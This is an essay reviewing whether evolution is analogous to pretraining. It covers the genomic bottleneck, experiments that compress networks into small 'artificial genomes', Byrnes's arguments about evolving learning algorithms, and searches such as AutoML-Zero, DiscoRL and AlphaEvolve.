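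Most networks can't be generated from a short description. A genome of n bits can specify at most 2ⁿ different networks. If the weights take N bits, there are 2ᴺ possible networks, so the genome can specify at most one in 2ᴺ⁻ⁿ of them. With a 10-bit genome and a 20-bit network, that is 1,024 networks out of about a million. For a real brain, the share is far smaller. Evolution could build a ready-trained network only if some useful networks are among those the genome can specify, and we can't determine whether they are by comparing the size of the genome with the size of the network.

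Evolution clearly can't match pretraining for some of what a language model knows, such as unrelated names and dates. These facts don't follow from any rule, so each has to be stored separately. If a model knows 100 million of them and each takes 20 bits, they fill 250 MB, at least three times as much as all the functional DNA in the human genome. Skills might be different, because one rule can cover many cases.

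### The genomic bottleneck and innate behaviour

The genome can hold far less information than the brain's wiring contains, a gap researchers call the genomic bottleneck. Zador calculated its size for the human brain. The brain has about 10¹¹ neurons, so naming the target of one connection takes log₂ 10¹¹, or about 37 bits. With 1,000 connections per neuron, there are 10¹⁴ connections, and listing them all takes 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits. The genome can hold about 6 × 10⁹ bits, several hundred thousand times less.

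The genome of the worm *C. elegans* is large enough to list all the connections in its nervous system. Shuvaev and colleagues calculate that a table of the connections among its 302 neurons takes about 90,000 bits, while its genome can hold 200 million. The human genome is only about 30 times as long as the worm's, but the human cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, has about 10 billion neurons. Listing their connections would take at least 10¹⁵ bits, far more than the genome can hold.

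These figures are for wiring in which any neuron might connect to any other. They exceed what the genome has to specify, because learning and chance determine many of an adult's connections. The bottleneck therefore rules out a genome that lists the adult brain's connections, but it doesn't show how much of the wiring is innate.

Zador argues that evolution is largely a form of pretraining, because young animals have so little time to learn. He cites an image-recognition system that trained on more than 10 million labelled examples. A child who asked one question every second, day and night, would need nearly four months to collect that many answers. Many AI researchers concluded that children must have a powerful way to learn from experience without labels. Zador replies that even this would be too slow for other animals. A colt walks within hours, and spiders are born ready to hunt. He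 concludes that most animal behaviour comes from wiring that is present at birth and shaped by natural selection.

Selection would often favour such wiring. Zador imagines a species that is 98% as capable at birth as it will ever be, competing with one that starts at 50% and needs a month to catch up. More of the first species survive that month, and they can breed sooner. Shuvaev and colleagues put this into a formula for the chance p that an animal is still alive:

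p(next step) = p(now) × [1 − α(1 − c)]

Here c is how often the animal makes the right choice, and α is how dangerous a wrong choice is. If α is 0.1, an animal that chooses correctly 94% of the time has a 94% chance of surviving ten steps. One that guesses among ten options and doesn't improve has a 39% chance. Shuvaev and colleagues admit that the formula doesn't explain why young mammals are helpless for so long.

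That exception matters here because humans are among the most helpless. Zador calls humans an outlier and says they may spend more time learning than any other animal. He also accepts that learning works better than instinct when conditions change within a lifetime. For example, a fruit-eating animal can inherit a tendency to look for trees, but it has to learn where the local fruit trees are. His argument is therefore strong for spiders but much weaker for the human abilities that people most often compare with those of language models.

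An animal that performs well at birth might have practised beforehand. Neurons fire spontaneously in the womb, and this activity helps to adjust their connections. Barabási, Beynon and colleagues (2023), in *Complex computation from developmental priors*, describe how chemical gradients first connect the eye to a part of the midbrain, and how spontaneous activity then refines the map before the eyes open. But they also cite experiments on ferrets in which neurons became selective for the angle of a line before the eyes opened, even when researchers had silenced the activity. Even where such practice matters, it doesn't undermine Zador's argument, because spontaneous activity carries little information about the outside world. Any match between the finished circuit and that world still comes mainly from the genome.

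Zador suggests that "supervised evolution" would be about as accurate a name as "supervised learning" for training a network from random weights, because the network has to acquire both what an animal inherits and what it learns. He doesn't conclude that engineers already do what evolution did, and his position is close to Amodei's.

### A small network that generates a large one

If Zador is right, some useful networks must have very short descriptions. Shuvaev and colleagues, including Zador, looked for such descriptions by building an artificial genome, a small neural network that produces the weights of a larger one. Each neuron in the large network has a binary label, which loosely represents the mix of molecules on a real neuron's surface. The small network takes the labels of two neurons as input and outputs the strength of the connection between them. Running it on every pair of connected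 neurons produces all the large network's weights.

Their simplest test used MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The large network had 784 inputs (one per pixel), 800 neurons in the middle and 10 outputs, with 636,010 parameters altogether. Each label had ten digits. The artificial genome, which was really three small networks for different parts of the large one, had as few as 613 parameters and at most 1,973. Training alternated between the large and small networks:

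1. Start the large network with random weights and train it by gradient descent on 10,000 images.
2. Train the small networks, also by gradient descent, to predict the large network's new weights from the labels.
3. Replace the large network's weights with these predictions.
4. Train the large network again from there, and repeat the cycle 500 times.

The small networks can't reproduce an arbitrary set of weights, because they have too few parameters. Each cycle therefore moves the large network toward a better solution and then back toward one that the small networks can describe. In symbols, the aim is to find a genome G that minimises

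J = E₀(G) + λH(G)

E₀ is the large network's error before any training of its own, H is the complexity of the genome, and λ is the weight given to complexity. In practice, Shuvaev and colleagues chose a genome size and minimised the error for that size. They then generated a large network and tested it, without further training, on images not used in the process.

| Task | Parameters in the large network | Compression | Result before training | Result after ordinary training |
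|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 636,010 | 322-fold | 94% correct | 98% correct |
| MNIST | 636,010 | 1,038-fold | 79% correct | 98% correct |
| CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs) | 1.4 million | 92-fold | 76% correct | 89% correct |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.4 million | 361-fold | 56% correct | 89% correct |
| BeamRider (a video game) | 3.3 million | 492-fold | Nearly the trained score | Twice the starting score |
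| HalfCheetah (a simulated running animal) | 6,092 | 4.9-fold | Nearly the trained score | Runs, often in odd ways |

Guessing would give 10% accuracy on both image tasks, so the generated networks had inherited some skill. In BeamRider, the network still played its first games extremely well at up to about 3,500-fold compression, and results were similar in Space Invaders.

In a control experiment on MNIST, Shuvaev and colleagues shuffled the generated weights, which kept the mix of strong and weak connections but randomized their positions. Accuracy before training fell to chance, so the initial skill depended on where the connections were. But the shuffled network then learned markedly faster. A network can therefore benefit from inheriting a good mix of connection strengths even when their positions are random, and that mix takes very little information to specify.

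The compression figures don't count some information that the experimenters supplied. Each pixel's label contained its row and column, so the small networks didn't have to learn which pixels were neighbours. The network for photographs had a convolutional architecture, in which each neuron receives input from a small patch of the image and the same weights apply to every patch. Engineers chose that architecture because it suits images, and an animal's genome would have to encode its equivalent.

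### From digit recognition to a brain

The MNIST results show that useful networks with short descriptions exist, but not that evolution could find them, because both loops used gradient descent and the trained weights fed directly into the artificial genome. Shuvaev and colleagues call this Lamarckian, after the old theory that parents pass on traits they acquire during life, and acknowledge that it is biologically unrealistic. No known mechanism writes learned changes in an adult's synapses into the DNA of eggs or sperm.

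They argue that ordinary evolution can produce much the same result through the Baldwin effect. If a behaviour is vital, animals that learn it quickly leave more offspring. Selection then favours animals with less of it left to learn, until the behaviour is innate. This is plausible, but the experiment doesn't test it. Selection also gets far less information from a generation than gradient descent gets from 10,000 labelled images.

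Barabási and colleagues avoid the Lamarckian step. In their model, the strength of a connection depends on which genes are active in the two neurons and on how the products of those genes interact:

W = X O Xᵀ

X lists how active each gene is in each neuron, O lists how strongly each pair of gene products interacts, and W is the resulting table of weights. (Xᵀ is X with its rows and columns swapped.) If one neuron has 2 units of product A, another has 3 units of product B, and the interaction between A and B has a strength of 0.1, that pair of products adds 2 × 0.1 × 3 = 0.6 to the connection's weight. After each batch of images, the program uses gradient descent to adjust only X and O, then replaces W with a new one built from them.

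This rule alone compressed very little. For a simple digit-recognition network with 7,840 weights, reaching 80% accuracy took five genes and about half as many parameters as the network had weights. Compression was much greater once gene activity depended on position. Each gene then had a centre, neurons closer to it had more of the gene's product, and three numbers described the gene's pattern in a layer. With about 160 numbers, the rule generated a network of more than 600,000 weights that classified over 80% of digits correctly, a compression of roughly 4,000-fold.

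But the 4,000-fold compression depends heavily on the task. Barabási and colleagues compared their model with a non-biological method that builds the weights from fixed random patterns and learns only how to combine them. For the larger network, the random patterns did about as well as the genetic rule. Digit recognition is evidently easy enough that many kinds of short description work, so the MNIST result is weak evidence about what a genome could do for a harder skill.

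A third experiment used mutation and selection, unlike these two. According to *Building functional and mechanistic models of cortical computation* (2025), Stöckl, Lang and Maass (2022) used evolution strategies to tune the probabilities that nearby neurons of different types connect. The resulting networks could carry out some computations and control movement without learning. Evolution set only these probabilities, so individual connections were left to chance, as they often are in a real brain. This is better evidence that a search without gradients can find innate skills, though again on a small scale.

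A human brain would need much more compression than any of these networks. In Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory's *The next evolution of AI begins with ours*, Alexei Koulakov, one of Shuvaev's co-authors, says that the wiring of the cortex could hold about 280 TB. He says the genome would have to compress this about 400,000-fold, which no current technology can do. That figure assumes that the genome's whole capacity is available. If only the 55 to 85 MB of functional DNA is available, the ratio rises to between 3 and 5 million. But the genome doesn't have to reproduce the learned and accidental parts of the wiring, so the innate part needs less compression than either figure suggests.

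A larger brain may also be easier to compress in proportion to its size. Doubling the number of neurons quadruples the number of possible connections, but each neuron's label needs only one more binary digit. Labels of 34 binary digits are enough to distinguish all 10 billion neurons in the cortex. Shuvaev and colleagues calculate that the smallest possible artificial genome, just large enough to give every neuron a different label, grows only with the logarithm of the number of neurons. The size needed for the brain to do anything useful depends on the skills the genome has to encode, and nobody has measured that size for a mammal.

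### Whether the bottleneck helps animals generalise

Zador suspects that the bottleneck is an advantage. A learner with many adjustable numbers can fit its examples perfectly and still be wrong about new ones. A straight line through 2, 4, 6, 8 gives 10 as the next number, but Zador points out that a more flexible curve can pass through the same four numbers and then go to 42. Methods that push a learner toward simpler solutions are called regularisation. A small genome might have a similar effect by forcing evolution to pass on general wiring patterns instead of details that suited one ancestor's surroundings. Zador's example is that the visual and auditory cortex have quite similar wiring, although they do different jobs.

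Shuvaev and colleagues tested this idea by moving their compressed networks to new tasks, with mixed results. They started with Fashion-MNIST, which has the same format as MNIST but shows clothing instead of handwritten digits. A network generated by the genome trained on digits learned the new task somewhat more slowly than a network that started with random weights. They attribute this to the simplicity of handwritten digits, which a network can learn to recognize without learning anything general about images.

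The photograph task went better. A network started from the genome trained on CIFAR-10 photographs learned to read house numbers as well as one started from a direct copy of all the trained weights, with 92 times fewer parameters to pass on. When only the earliest layer was transferred, which detects simple visual features, the network started from the genome reached 50% accuracy in 3.2 passes through the data, compared with 4.8 for the direct copy. Transferring the last two layers made learning slower than starting from scratch. On the original photographs, the network started from the genome started ahead of an ordinary network but then improved no faster.

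The most striking example of generalisation is the simulated cheetah. With ordinary training, it often earned its reward by tumbling on its head or sliding on its back, whereas the compressed networks learned only conventional running. When Shuvaev and colleagues raised gravity by 50%, neither kind of network ran well at first, but the compressed networks recovered much faster, apparently because they had no odd movements to unlearn. The compression was only 4.9-fold, however, so this result is weak evidence about a bottleneck as narrow as the genome's.

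Barabási and colleagues tried a task closer to inheriting an ability to learn. Their networks saw one example each of five unfamiliar handwritten characters, took two training steps and then had to classify new examples. The outer loop selected starting weights that made these two steps work well. Networks scored 89.5% without compression, 90.5% with 10-fold compression, 89.3% with 25-fold and 83.2% with 1,000-fold. The uncompressed network learned fastest, but its accuracy fell with further training, while the accuracy of the compressed networks held steady.

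*Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck* (2026) reports larger benefits for recurrent networks, whose neurons feed back into each other. Networks generated through a bottleneck solved two tasks more efficiently than directly trained ones, and the difference grew as the tasks became more complex. The bottlenecked networks' weights also followed simpler patterns. These results are consistent with the idea that compression can help, but the networks and tasks are far simpler than animal brains and behavior.

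Critics object that the genome's size can't be what forces evolution to compress, because the genome has plenty of room. About nine-tenths of human DNA shows no sign of selection, and if animals benefited from inheriting more information, selection could have stored it there. Zador, by contrast, argues that a longer human genome was possible, since the lungfish has a far longer one, and he takes this as a hint that a short genome is better. But if most of the lungfish's DNA does nothing, its genome may contain no more useful information than ours.

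One answer to the critics is that carrying unused DNA does an organism almost no harm, whereas selection has to protect useful DNA from mutation. But each useful letter has to help enough to survive mutation, and that threshold stays roughly the same however many other useful letters there are, so it does little to limit the total. The slow rate at which selection adds information is a more likely limit. Parents also can't put what they have learned into their DNA, and much of it would be out of date in a few generations. Any of these could explain why animals inherit so little, even if a small genome is not an advantage in itself.

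Evolution may also favour compact solutions even without a limit on genome size. Suppose one way to produce a behaviour needs 100 particular DNA letters and another needs only 90. The other ten letters can be anything, so about a million times as many genomes contain the shorter version (4¹⁰ = 1,048,576). A blind search is therefore far more likely to find it, and a random mutation is less likely to break it.

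The experiments support the claim that describing a small network compactly can make it more robust and sometimes easier to adapt. They don't show that a small genome made animals intelligent. Showing that would require comparing genomes of different sizes under mutation and selection, in animals that also learn during their lives.

### The newborn zebra and the web-building spider

Karpathy's zebra looks like a clear case of inherited weights, because running is complicated, the zebra has hardly any time to practise, and a badly wired newborn would soon be eaten. But a complicated movement doesn't always need a long description. Shuvaev and colleagues compressed their cheetah's controller 4.9-fold, from 6,092 parameters to about 1,240, which take up about 5 KB at 32 bits each. The functional part of the human genome, which is presumably similar in size to a zebra's, could hold more than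 10,000 such descriptions.

Running is much harder for a real zebra than for the simulated cheetah, which has only six joints to control, runs on flat ground and receives exact measurements of its own position and speed. A zebra has to see where it is going and coordinate far more muscles. Still, a hundred times the information in the cheetah's compressed controller would fill less than 1% of the zebra's functional DNA. The genome's size is therefore no reason to doubt that the zebra inherits a nearly finished skill.

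However, the zebra can't inherit everything it does in those first minutes. Its DNA can't include a picture of its mother, so it has to learn which animal to follow. Zador describes the same combination of inheritance and learning in how primates recognise faces. Monkeys that have never seen a face prefer faces the first time they see any, but they have to learn to recognise individuals.

Web-building in spiders is a harder case. A gait repeats the same cycle, and a wiring rule can repeat too, but building a web requires different stages in the right order, and the spider has to fit the web to whatever twigs are available. Shuvaev and colleagues cite web-building as specialised knowledge that simple repeating modules can't encode. They didn't try to model it, and their successes with digits and video games don't show how web-building works.

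The spider may choose each move by rules based on the positions of the threads it has already laid, without a plan of the whole web. The unfinished web would then act as a memory, and the genome's description of the skill could be short. The spider's nervous system is also far smaller than a mammal's, so encoding it in a genome requires less compression. Whatever the mechanism, the spider has a specific and useful skill that it didn't learn during its life. This counts against a strong claim that Patel put to Karpathy in their Dwarkesh Podcast interview, that evolution supplies an algorithm for finding knowledge and not really the knowledge itself. But Patel was defending a view about people, and it may be closer to the truth for them.

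### Inherited skills and the ability to learn

Karpathy replied to Patel that pretraining does two separate things. A model picks up facts, and it also develops circuits for recognising patterns, solving problems and learning from its context. He thinks the facts may even hold models back, because models rely on them too much in unfamiliar situations. He would like to remove much of the knowledge and keep what he calls the "cognitive core".

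With this distinction, the size argument applies mainly to facts. Evolution can't have given people anything like a language model's store of them. Whether it could have given them something like a cognitive core depends on how large the core is, which nobody knows. At 16 bits per weight, 55 to 85 MB holds only 28 to 43 million parameters, which would make a very small language model, and the same DNA also has to build the rest of the body. An inherited core would therefore have to be compressed, or take the form of a learning method that builds the core afresh in each child. Karpathy agreed with Patel that DNA doesn't store the brain's weights, and said that there must be "miraculous compression" and some learning algorithms in the genome.

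In an interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, Sutskever proposed a way to tell inherited skills from a general ability to learn. He thinks evolution probably contributed a great deal to people's vision, hearing and movement, because their ancestors needed these abilities for hundreds of millions of years. He says a five-year-old who has seen little of the world can already recognise cars well enough to drive. But evolution had no chance to build in mathematics or programming, so if people also learn these quickly and reliably, they probably have a better way of learning.

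This is a sensible test, but it doesn't cleanly separate the two explanations. People could be reusing older abilities when they do mathematics, such as judging distances or keeping track of objects, so some of their advantage could still come from what they inherit about the world. The test is evidence against the idea that people are born with something like a model pretrained on mathematics or code.

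Patel has another objection that doesn't depend on size. If pretraining brought a model to the point where evolution leaves a newborn, the model should then learn new skills about as easily as people do. But in his Dwarkesh Podcast essay, Patel says that companies pay hundreds of experts to produce examples and grading rules for each additional skill, while an educated person doesn't need 100 professors to learn a new programming language. He raised a similar point with Amodei, who answered that developers train models on many tasks to get them to generalise, rather than to teach every skill separately. Amodei said that earlier language models had generalised once their training text became broad enough, and that trained models also learn very well within a context of a million tokens.

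That last point only partly supports Buckman's pairing of in-context learning with lifetime learning. By Patel's estimate, a million tokens is about as much language as a person takes in during a month of childhood. In the Dwarkesh Podcast interview with Karpathy, Patel calculated that the open model Llama 3 70B stores about 0.07 bits in its weights for each token of pretraining text, while each token in its context takes up about 320 KB of temporary memory, some 35 million times as much. A person needs something like this detailed short-term memory, but also has to turn some of it into lasting changes in the brain. Karpathy suggests that this happens partly during sleep and says that language models have no equivalent.

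The amounts of information also fit Amodei's middle position better than Buckman's. A leading model's weights take up about 10 TB, which is about 13,000 times the capacity of the genome but about a thirtieth of the 280 TB that the wiring of the cortex could hold. The weights at the end of pretraining are therefore far closer in size to the connections of an adult brain, which formed partly through learning, than to the DNA a newborn inherits. The comparison is rough, because these figures are capacities and a synapse is not equivalent to a weight.

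## Evolution as a search over architectures and learning rules

The genome is too small to list the connections of a trained brain, but it has plenty of room for instructions on how to build a brain that learns. A program of 20,000 lines with 50 characters each is 1 MB, so the 55 to 85 MB of functional DNA could hold dozens of such programs. One view is that evolution found the brain's layout, its settings and the rule by which experience changes its synapses, and that experience fills in the rest.

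However, a search over architectures and learning rules can mean either choosing settings for an existing algorithm or inventing the algorithm itself. Suppose an engineer writes a training program with ten settings, such as the number of layers and the learning rate, and lets a computer choose among eight options for each. There are about a billion combinations, so the computer's choice amounts to 30 bits of design. Every combination runs the same algorithm the engineer wrote. Inventing that algorithm is a much bigger job, because it includes working out that there should be layers and a learning rate. Evolution had to do both jobs. AI developers can automate the choice of settings without automating the invention of algorithms, and examples of automated choice are poor evidence about invention.

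### Byrnes's three conditions

Byrnes builds his 2021 essay, *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, on this distinction. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do roughly any intellectual work people can. He says the evolution analogy describes a project only if it meets three conditions:

1. People write an outer algorithm that automatically searches for an inner one.
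2. The outer algorithm does most of the real design work, so people may have no idea how the inner one operates.
3. The inner algorithm is the intelligence by itself, and can answer a hard question without the outer one running.

Evolution meets all three conditions, since a person can think through a hard question without further natural selection. Byrnes expects AGI projects to meet at most two. A project that fails the second condition is tuning an algorithm that people wrote. One that fails the third has a learning algorithm that keeps changing the system while the system is working, as human learning does.

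He prefers the "genome = code" mapping, which compares the genome to the code for training and running a model, and a lifetime of learning to the training run. Evolution has no counterpart in training, because engineers write the code. The mapping distinguishes the learned parts of a system from the unlearned parts, but it gives no reason to expect engineers to work as slowly or as blindly as selection did.

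### Whether people should design learning algorithms

One of Byrnes's reasons is historical. The Wright brothers took ideas from soaring birds, but they didn't develop their aircraft over many generations by selecting the ones that flew best. People also wrote every well-known learning algorithm he could think of. AlphaStar, a program that plays the strategy game StarCraft, combines many learning methods, and as far as he knew, automatic search chose at most some of their settings.

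Jeff Clune, a computer scientist then at Uber AI Labs, drew the opposite lesson from history in *AI-GAs* (2019). Computer-vision researchers spent years designing the features their programs detected, such as particular patterns of edges, until networks that learned their own features did better. Clune expects learning to replace hand design in the rest of the system too. His "AI-generating algorithms" would search for architectures and learning algorithms, and automatically create the environments in which to train and test them. Otherwise, he argues, researchers have to discover every building block of intelligence by hand and then get them all to work together. He cites evolution as proof that the automatic approach can succeed, though it doesn't show that researchers have enough computing power to do the same.

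Byrnes argues that automatic search works best for algorithms that take little compute to run and are too complicated for people to write. This would explain why search produced image classifiers, and why people are more likely to design learning algorithms themselves. An image classifier runs thousands of times a second and has to capture what trucks look like from every side. A learning algorithm can occupy a supercomputer for weeks, and Byrnes thinks it rests on a few simple principles, for example that things close together in space and time are often related.

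The point about cost is strong when each trial is long. Suppose a company trains 1,000 variants of a learning algorithm for a month, keeps the best one, and repeats this for ten years. Picking one out of 1,000 supplies 10 bits, so the 120,000 training runs would supply 1,200 bits. That is enough to choose among eight options for each of 400 settings, but only enough to specify three 50-character lines of code. Byrnes expects that researchers would instead study each result, form hypotheses and run small tests. But a search can also use tasks that take minutes, if what works on those tasks also works on larger ones, and it can extract more than one score from each trial.

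It is less clear that learning algorithms are simple. Gradient descent can be written in one line, but Byrnes believes that the brain uses different kinds of learning in the cortex, the cerebellum and several other regions, and that AGI will probably need most of them. A system with that many interacting parts might be hard to design even if each part is simple. Byrnes replies that programmers have already built learning systems with all those kinds of parts.

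He also argues that search produces slow programs. If an algorithm needs to sort a list and the programmers don't know this, gradient descent may build a clumsy sorting routine out of matrix multiplications. A programmer who knew would use the chip's fast operations for comparing numbers, and the result could run many orders of magnitude faster. This is a good argument against encoding a learning algorithm in a network's weights, but it doesn't apply to searches that produce ordinary code, which a person or a compiler can speed up.

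### A learner that nobody wrote

Language models are the most obvious difficulty for Byrnes's position. Gradient descent finds weights that let a model learn from context, and nobody wrote the procedure it uses to do so. People designed the architecture and the loss, but the first condition clearly holds and the second largely holds.

Byrnes conceded that GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, learns in a sense, but he doubted that such a model could keep extending its knowledge without further changes to its weights. A person who has never seen a hat made of bananas can understand one immediately by combining two familiar ideas, but learning linear algebra is different because each new concept depends on earlier new ones. Critics replied that a model could store what it learns in an external memory instead of changing its weights. Defenders of Byrnes's view answered that stored notes aren't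 organised the way an expert's knowledge is. An experienced bicycle mechanic, for example, recognises a loose chain without looking it up.

Byrnes also thought training would work against this kind of learner. The more a model knows at the start, the less it gains from learning during a task, so he expected training to favour knowledge over the ability to learn. But pretraining rewards both, because much of what a text contains is specific to that text. If a novel mentions on its first page that an invented character is left-handed, a model cannot know this beforehand, and it will predict later pages better if it learns the fact from the context.

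Recent models come closer to meeting the third condition. *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans*, by Ou, reports on a test in which models play a board game ten times. Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2, all from late 2026, are the first to improve substantially from game to game. Ten games is much less practice than the years a person spends learning a profession, but learning without weight changes has gone further than one would have predicted from GPT-3.

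### Architecture search and AutoML-Zero

Early attempts to automate network design mostly tuned what people had built. In *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Barret Zoph and Quoc Le used one network to propose designs for another. Their program trained 12,800 designs on the CIFAR-10 photographs, and the best had an error rate of 3.65%, slightly better than similar networks designed by people. Zoph and Le had already chosen the types of layer, the ways to connect them and the use of gradient descent. Liam Li and Ameet Talwalkar found in 2019 that picking designs at random from a similar set of options, with some standard shortcuts, did about as well as leading search methods, so the people who chose the options evidently contributed much of the benefit.

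*AutoML-Zero* (Real, Liang and colleagues, 2020) searched for the whole learning algorithm. Each candidate was a program with three functions that set up its memory, made predictions and learned from each example. All three began empty. Mutations added, removed or changed basic mathematical operations, such as multiplying two lists of numbers. The search repeatedly copied and mutated the best of a small random group of programs, and discarded the oldest in the population.

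Starting from nothing, this process found linear models, then gradient descent, and eventually small neural networks trained by backpropagation. This is the best evidence that mutation and selection can invent a learning rule. But the process only rediscovered methods that people had known for decades. The tasks were also tiny, such as telling two kinds of small image apart, so each trial took very little compute.

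A later search started from a good human design and produced something new. In *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms* (2023), Chen, Liang and colleagues began with a version of Adam, a popular training method, evolved its code, and simplified the result by hand. The resulting algorithm, Lion, uses only the sign of each averaged slope and needs about half as much memory as Adam for its running averages. Lion is an exception to Byrnes's claim that people invent all the useful learning algorithms, although it changes one component of training and leaves backpropagation in place.

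### A learned rule for reinforcement learning

Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025) searched for a larger component, the rule that tells a reinforcement-learning agent how to change after it acts and receives rewards. People normally write this rule as a set of equations. In their system, DiscoRL, a neural network called the meta-network takes its place:

1. Many agents play different games, and the meta-network reads their actions, rewards and predictions.
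2. It outputs targets, and each agent adjusts its weights to bring its own outputs closer to them.
3. The program calculates how a small change to the meta-network would have affected the agents' later performance, and adjusts the meta-network accordingly.

The last step is to use gradient descent in the outer loop. It works backwards through the agents' learning to calculate which way to adjust each weight in the meta-network, which provides far more information than a single score. This weakens Byrnes's argument about how much computation the search needs.

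*Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2020), by some of the same researchers, learned a rule from much simpler tasks and described its aim as similar to Clune's search for learning algorithms. For DiscoRL, Oh and colleagues used full video games. They trained one version, Disco57, on 57 Atari games, where it beat all earlier rules. It also did well on two sets of games it had never encountered. They then added those games to train Disco103, and tested both versions on three more. The rules improved as the training games became more numerous and varied. The agents also learned to predict things nobody had specified, such as when a large reward was coming.

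In 2021 Byrnes wrote that he knew of no state-of-the-art results from this kind of search. DiscoRL has since produced one, but it still doesn't design a learner from scratch. People chose the games and their rewards, the agents' architecture, the form of the meta-network and the use of gradient descent to move agents toward their targets. The search also needed a lot of hardware. According to *GREMLIN* (Gaspard, 2026), discovering Disco103 took 60 hours on 2,048 processor cores.

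The rule's advantage also depends on how engineers use it. Gaspard trained small agents on six human-designed games for 4 million steps each, and compared Disco103 with DQN, a standard method that DeepMind researchers published in 2015. Disco103 had the higher average score on only two games. It scored 874 on Q*bert, compared with 409 for DQN, but 94 on a simulated moon landing, compared with 188 for DQN. Gaspard's agents were much smaller than those Oh and colleagues developed the rule for, and on the Atari games they read the console's memory instead of the screen.

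Gaspard also learned a new rule from sixteen games whose physics and rewards came from random neural networks, a small step toward Clune's automatically created environments. Agents using it did better than agents using the untrained rule on all 26 test games, including ten that it hadn't trained on, so training on random games can produce improvements that carry over to new games. But the learned rule still does worse than DQN, which people designed, on nearly all 26.

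Cooperation also tests how far the rule transfers, because Disco103 came from games in which the agent is the only learner. Luo and Li (2026), in *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation*, paired it with partners that were learning too. In short runs of a navigation task, the team's score rose, but the partner had produced the improvement. When the Disco103 agent was put back with its original, untrained partner, it did slightly worse than before training. The rule did better in Overcooked, a cooperative kitchen game. Agents trained with a standard human-designed method scored 18.5 with their usual partners and 3.0 with unfamiliar ones, while Disco103 agents scored 10.0 with unfamiliar partners.

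### AlphaEvolve and its successors

Since 2025, much of the work on automated design has used language models to write the mutations. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google DeepMind system that keeps a population of programs, shows some of the better ones to a language model, and asks for changes. An automatic evaluator runs and scores each new program. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) compares this loop with natural selection, with the model supplying the variation and the evaluator supplying the fitness.

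People provide the evaluator, a description of the problem and a working but mediocre first program. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts using AlphaEvolve spent many months discovering hidden constraints in their problems and adjusting the scoring so that the search led to valid solutions.

Novikov and colleagues report that AlphaEvolve made a piece of code used to train Google's Gemini models 23% faster, which cut their total training time by 1%. That saves a lot of money on a run that size, but the code performs the same calculation as before, so the speedup doesn't change what the models learn.

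Other searches have changed learning rules. In *Discovering Multi-Agent Learning Algorithms with LLMs*, Google DeepMind used AlphaEvolve to modify a method for games with hidden information, such as poker. The method keeps a tally of how much better each alternative choice would have done. AlphaEvolve found a version that adjusts how quickly old tallies fade according to how unstable the tallies are, and it beat the best existing methods. In *Evolutionary Discovery of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms via Large Language Models* (2026), the search could rewrite the update rule but not the network (two layers of 256 units), the optimiser or the learning rate, which makes any gain easier to attribute to the rule.

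*RLDISCOVER* (2026) reports larger gains. On 17 simulated control tasks, evolved algorithms improved on a standard method called SAC by a median of 39.8%. A simulated cheetah's running score rose from 302 to 647, while a four-legged robot that already walked well gained less than 1%. The baseline was the project's own version of SAC, so the results don't show that the evolved algorithms beat the best human-designed algorithm for each task.

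The open system *CodeEvolve* (Assumpção, Ferreira and colleagues, 2025) matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine benchmarks. NVIDIA's AVO, from March 2026, produces mutations differently. AlphaEvolve's language model writes each change in one go and can't test it first (University of Virginia, *Module*, a course page on coding agents). AVO gives the job to a full coding agent, which can run the program, find out what is slow, consult documentation and try again.

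A high final score doesn't show whether such a system invented something or only tuned existing code. In *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) examined 121 runs of four systems on 16 problems in mathematics and competitive programming. They sorted every edit into nine types, and changes to numerical settings were the most common. Edits to a program's structure were rarer, but their odds of raising the score were about 1.5 times those of other edits.

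They then took programs from the middle of mathematics runs and tuned only the numbers in them, using a standard method with 24 trials. In 13 of 15 cases, the tuned program matched or beat the best one from the full run. So the later part of a run often spent more time and resources doing what an ordinary tuning method does quickly. The systems also wasted effort by restoring old code, as about 30% of the lines they added were exact copies of lines they had deleted earlier. This has a loose parallel in biology, where mutations can reverse earlier ones.

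### Why a language model's edits are not blind mutations

Mutations in DNA arise without regard to whether they will help, but the way an animal develops makes some effects more likely than others. For instance, one mutation can lengthen both of an animal's front legs, and an animal with matching legs is more likely to survive. But the cell has no process for identifying why the parent did badly and producing a mutation to correct it.

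A language model does something close to that. Suppose an improvement requires five particular consecutive tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000. Random typing would produce them once in about 3 × 10²³ attempts, so selection would have to supply 78 bits. A trained model that gives each correct token a probability of one in ten would produce them once in 100,000 attempts, so selection would have to supply only 17 bits. The other 61 bits come from what the model learned in training, mostly from text and code that people wrote.

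Pelleriti and colleagues tested how much the model contributes by taking 36 points where a run had reached a new best score and giving a model the same prompt ten more times. It almost never wrote the same program again, but the new programs typically recovered 76% of the original score. Much of each breakthrough therefore didn't depend on one lucky mutation, because the model could easily achieve it again once it had the right context.

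AlphaEvolve's success is therefore weak evidence that blind search could design a learning algorithm with a practical amount of compute. It doesn't fit either side of the original dispute very well. Byrnes predicted that people would design AGI's learning algorithm by studying the problem, forming hypotheses and running small tests, but an AI agent like the one in AVO follows much the same routine. In Byrnes's "genome = code" mapping, AI would take over the engineers' role and wouldn't need to imitate natural selection.

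### AI-designed training methods

In October 2026, the research group Epoch AI tested how well AI systems can fill that role by asking two models to invent a training method. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) compares the results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a method that humans had recently invented and neither model had seen.

*Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) introduced SDPO, a training method that uses the written feedback, such as error messages, that many reinforcement-learning tasks produce alongside a score. The model predicts each token of its attempt again with the feedback in its context, and these revised predictions become the training targets for the same model without the feedback. The model therefore gets a correction for every token instead of one score at the end.

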